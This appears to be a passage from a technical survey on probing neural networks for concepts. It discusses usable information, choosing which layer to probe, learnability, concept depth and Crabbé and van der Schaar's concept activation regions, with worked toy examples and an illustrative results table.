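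Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, but 500 images are still too few for a useful guarantee. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error for linear regressions whose weights and threshold together have a length of at most 1. If the images are scaled to a length of at most 1 and the labels are +1 and −1, the bound for 500 images guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within about 1.5 nats of the truth (a nat is 1.44 bits). Usable information cannot exceed 0.5 nats in this setup. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 nats takes about 480,000 images. Typical errors are much smaller than these worst-case guarantees, so the measurement is still worth making and repeating on fresh samples.

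Researchers disagree about which probe to use. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* treats probing as estimating mutual information and concludes that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tighter estimate. On that view, a linear model on pixels is a bad estimator, and for the trains one would replace it with a convolutional network. But by the data-processing inequality, perfect estimates could only stay level or fall from the image through each successive layer. They would show where a network discards information about a concept, but not where it makes the concept easier to use.

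*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a representation that encodes a label in a highly non-linear form, and so has high total information about the label but low usable information. The blog post *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* goes further and claims that a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict. One can use the linear measure without accepting this claim about what knowledge is.

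### Choosing a layer by how informative and regular it is

De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, who also proposed the six separability scores, apply this distinction to choosing which layer to probe. The choice matters because a probe's accuracy depends heavily on the layer it reads. *Concept Probing* (2025) proposes a method that automatically picks a layer for each concept, based on how informative and how regular the layer's representations are with respect to that concept. The paper reports tests of the method across different networks and datasets.

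Informativeness concerns how much information a layer holds, and regularity concerns how easy that information is to read. If "informative" means mutual information, that criterion alone would always favour the earliest layer or leave later layers tied with it, so a second criterion has to reward layers that arrange the information well. Regularity could mean several things, such as tight clusters of similar examples or a boundary of simple shape. If it means the accuracy of a linear classifier, the separability score is exactly the regularity of layer 0, since *Probing the Probes* counts the input as layer 0 in its definition of a linear probe. If it means clustering, a concept could be regular in the pixels yet have a separability score near chance.

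*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) argues that choosing the layer of a language model where a probe is most accurate confuses where the model stores a concept with where a probe recovers it most easily. The most accurate layer may only be the one where the example sentences differ most in their surface form. The paper proposes following the concept's direction from layer to layer and choosing the layer where that direction settles.

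*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that in the many networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, a layer can be easy to read because it carries forward what an earlier layer computed. The paper therefore looks for the layer at which the average probe score of positive examples rises most steeply, provided the probe's accuracy there is within a few per cent of the peak. The pixel score is useful here because there may be no steep rise for a concept that a linear model can already read from the image.

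### Learnability and depth

Two other measures of a concept's difficulty use a trained network instead of the pixels. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) names concept learnability as one of three factors that users of these explanations commonly overlook, along with the choice of dataset and the limits of human readers. The methods it examines run a trained model on a new labelled dataset and relate the model's outputs to the labels. Learnability is how well one can learn to predict the concept from the trained network's features. If those features predict a concept poorly but a class well, the concept is a doubtful explanation of the class.

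By this measure, a concept is hard when representing it doesn't help the network do its task, as with "open-roof car" in the train networks. "Long wagon" is easy in the Type C network but hard to read from single units of the Type A network, so learnability depends on both the concept and the network. To find out whether a concept is hard in itself, a researcher would have to average over many networks, and the result would still depend on what people usually train networks to do.

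The second measure, feature complexity, is how deep in a network a feature first becomes readable. It can be scored as the first layer at which a probe reaches, say, 90% of its best accuracy. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues sorted tasks for language models into factual, emotional and inferential ones, which they considered increasingly complex. They then trained probes at each layer to test the hypothesis that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. The 2025 study had no such independent ordering to compare with its separability scores.

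Depth and the pixel score give different results for colour. Colours are easy and objects hard when measured by depth, as in Kim and colleagues' probes, but the ImageNet attributes, which include three colours, have a slightly lower pixel score than the ten objects. The two studies used different images, which could explain some of the difference. An early layer also has an advantage over a linear model on pixels. Its units respond to a colour within a small patch, and the next step can combine patches from anywhere in the frame, so the colour need not stay in one place.

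Depth is also an imperfect measure because it changes with how the probe treats positions, as it did for the truck's blinkers, and with the network's design. A network with larger filters or fewer layers may reach the same computation at an earlier step.

### Concepts that form groups without a dividing plane

All the linear measures would miss a concept whose examples form several well-separated groups that no single plane can divide from the rest. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates the problem with a network that sorts animals into tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The network's last step is linear, so the layer before it has to make the four classes linearly separable. But that layer doesn't have to make the striped animals, tigers and zebras, linearly separable from the lions and cows.

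Suppose the tigers are at (1, 1), the zebras at (−1, −1), the lions at (1, −1) and the cows at (−1, 1). A linear classifier can identify every animal correctly by scoring tigers with h₁ + h₂, zebras with −h₁ − h₂, lions with h₁ − h₂ and cows with −h₁ + h₂, then picking the highest score. But the striped and unstriped animals both average (0, 0), so a logistic regression for "striped" predicts the same probability for every animal. No linear model for "striped" gets more than three of the four groups right.

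Crabbé and van der Schaar replace linear separability with a weaker condition, which they call smoothness. The layer must divide into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, and nearby points in a crowded part of the space must fall in the same region. To find the regions they use a kernel κ, a function that is large when two points are close. The concept density at a point h is its average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones:

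$$\rho(h)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(h,h_i^{+})-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(h,h_i^{-}).$$

With the common choice κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²) and one example of each animal, the density at the tigers works out as

$$\rho=\tfrac12\left(1+e^{-8\gamma}\right)-e^{-4\gamma}=\tfrac12\left(1-e^{-4\gamma}\right)^2,$$

which is positive for every γ above zero. It is the same at the zebras and has the opposite sign at the lions and cows, so the sign of the density identifies the striped animals without error. Computing the density at a new point requires a comparison with every example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which keeps only the examples that matter for the boundary. The region where it answers "present" is the concept activation region. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) groups this method with linear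 probes as ways of detecting whether a layer retains information about a concept.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared region classifiers with linear ones on handwritten digits, heartbeats and the CUB bird photographs. They trained each classifier on 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested it on a balanced set of 100. The region classifiers were substantially more accurate, especially in the deepest layers. They explain this pattern by Cover's theorem, since shallow layers have more dimensions, which makes linear separation easier. But the theorem concerns fitting the training examples, so it does not explain accuracy on new ones.

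Their second comparison concerns explanations. For each class, they correlated the share of examples that fall inside a concept's region with the share that people had labelled as showing the concept. The correlation was 0.86 for the birds and at least 0.99 for the other two datasets. For the corresponding linear probe score, it was between 0.52 and 0.74. The comparison is not quite even, because the linear score measures whether moving along the concept's direction raises the probability of the class, and a class could show a concept in every image without depending on it.

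Testing whether a concept forms a region can also be too lenient. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that are determined by the class, so "loop" is in effect a group of digits and a wing colour is a group of species. If the layer has one tight cluster per class, any group of classes forms a region, even a random one. The random groupings suggested earlier for the traffic signs are a necessary control here too.

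In a network trained to predict deaths from prostate cancer, classifiers recognised the five grades that doctors use with 90% to 100% accuracy. But doctors compute the grade from two scores that the network received as inputs. The example lacks a baseline with the same classifiers fitted to the network's inputs. That baseline would show how much of the accuracy the network added.

### One concept on every measure

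The twelve bars with reversed contrast are simple enough to score by hand on all of these measures. The values below are illustrative, not published measurements. They cover the raw pixels and two possible first layers. One layer computes the squared difference between each pixel and the one beneath it, as a network that sorts bars by direction might. The other keeps only the total brightness, which is enough to tell white bars from black ones.

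| Measure of "horizontal" | Applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total information | pixels | 1 bit |
| Best linear accuracy | pixels | 75% |
| Accuracy of a fitted logistic regression | pixels | 50% |
| Linear usable information | pixels | 0 bits |
| Linear usable information | squared differences | 1 bit |
| Learnability (best linear accuracy) | squared differences | 100% |
| Learnability (best linear accuracy) | total brightness | 50% |
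| Depth | network with squared differences | readable after layer 1 |
| Concept density, γ = 1, each bar left out in turn | pixels | 12 of 12 correct |
| Concept density, γ = 0.1, each bar left out in turn | pixels | 0 of 12 correct |

The two criteria for choosing a layer are that it be informative and regular. If regularity means linear accuracy, the pixels are informative but not regular, the brightness layer is neither, and the squared differences are both.

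The density works on the raw pixels because a white horizontal bar's nearest neighbour is a black horizontal bar in another row, which differs in only three pixels. A white vertical bar differs in four pixels and a black one in five. With γ = 1, an image's weight falls so quickly with distance that the nearest images determine the answer. With γ = 0.1, more distant images count almost as much, including the horizontal bar's own negative, which differs in all nine pixels.
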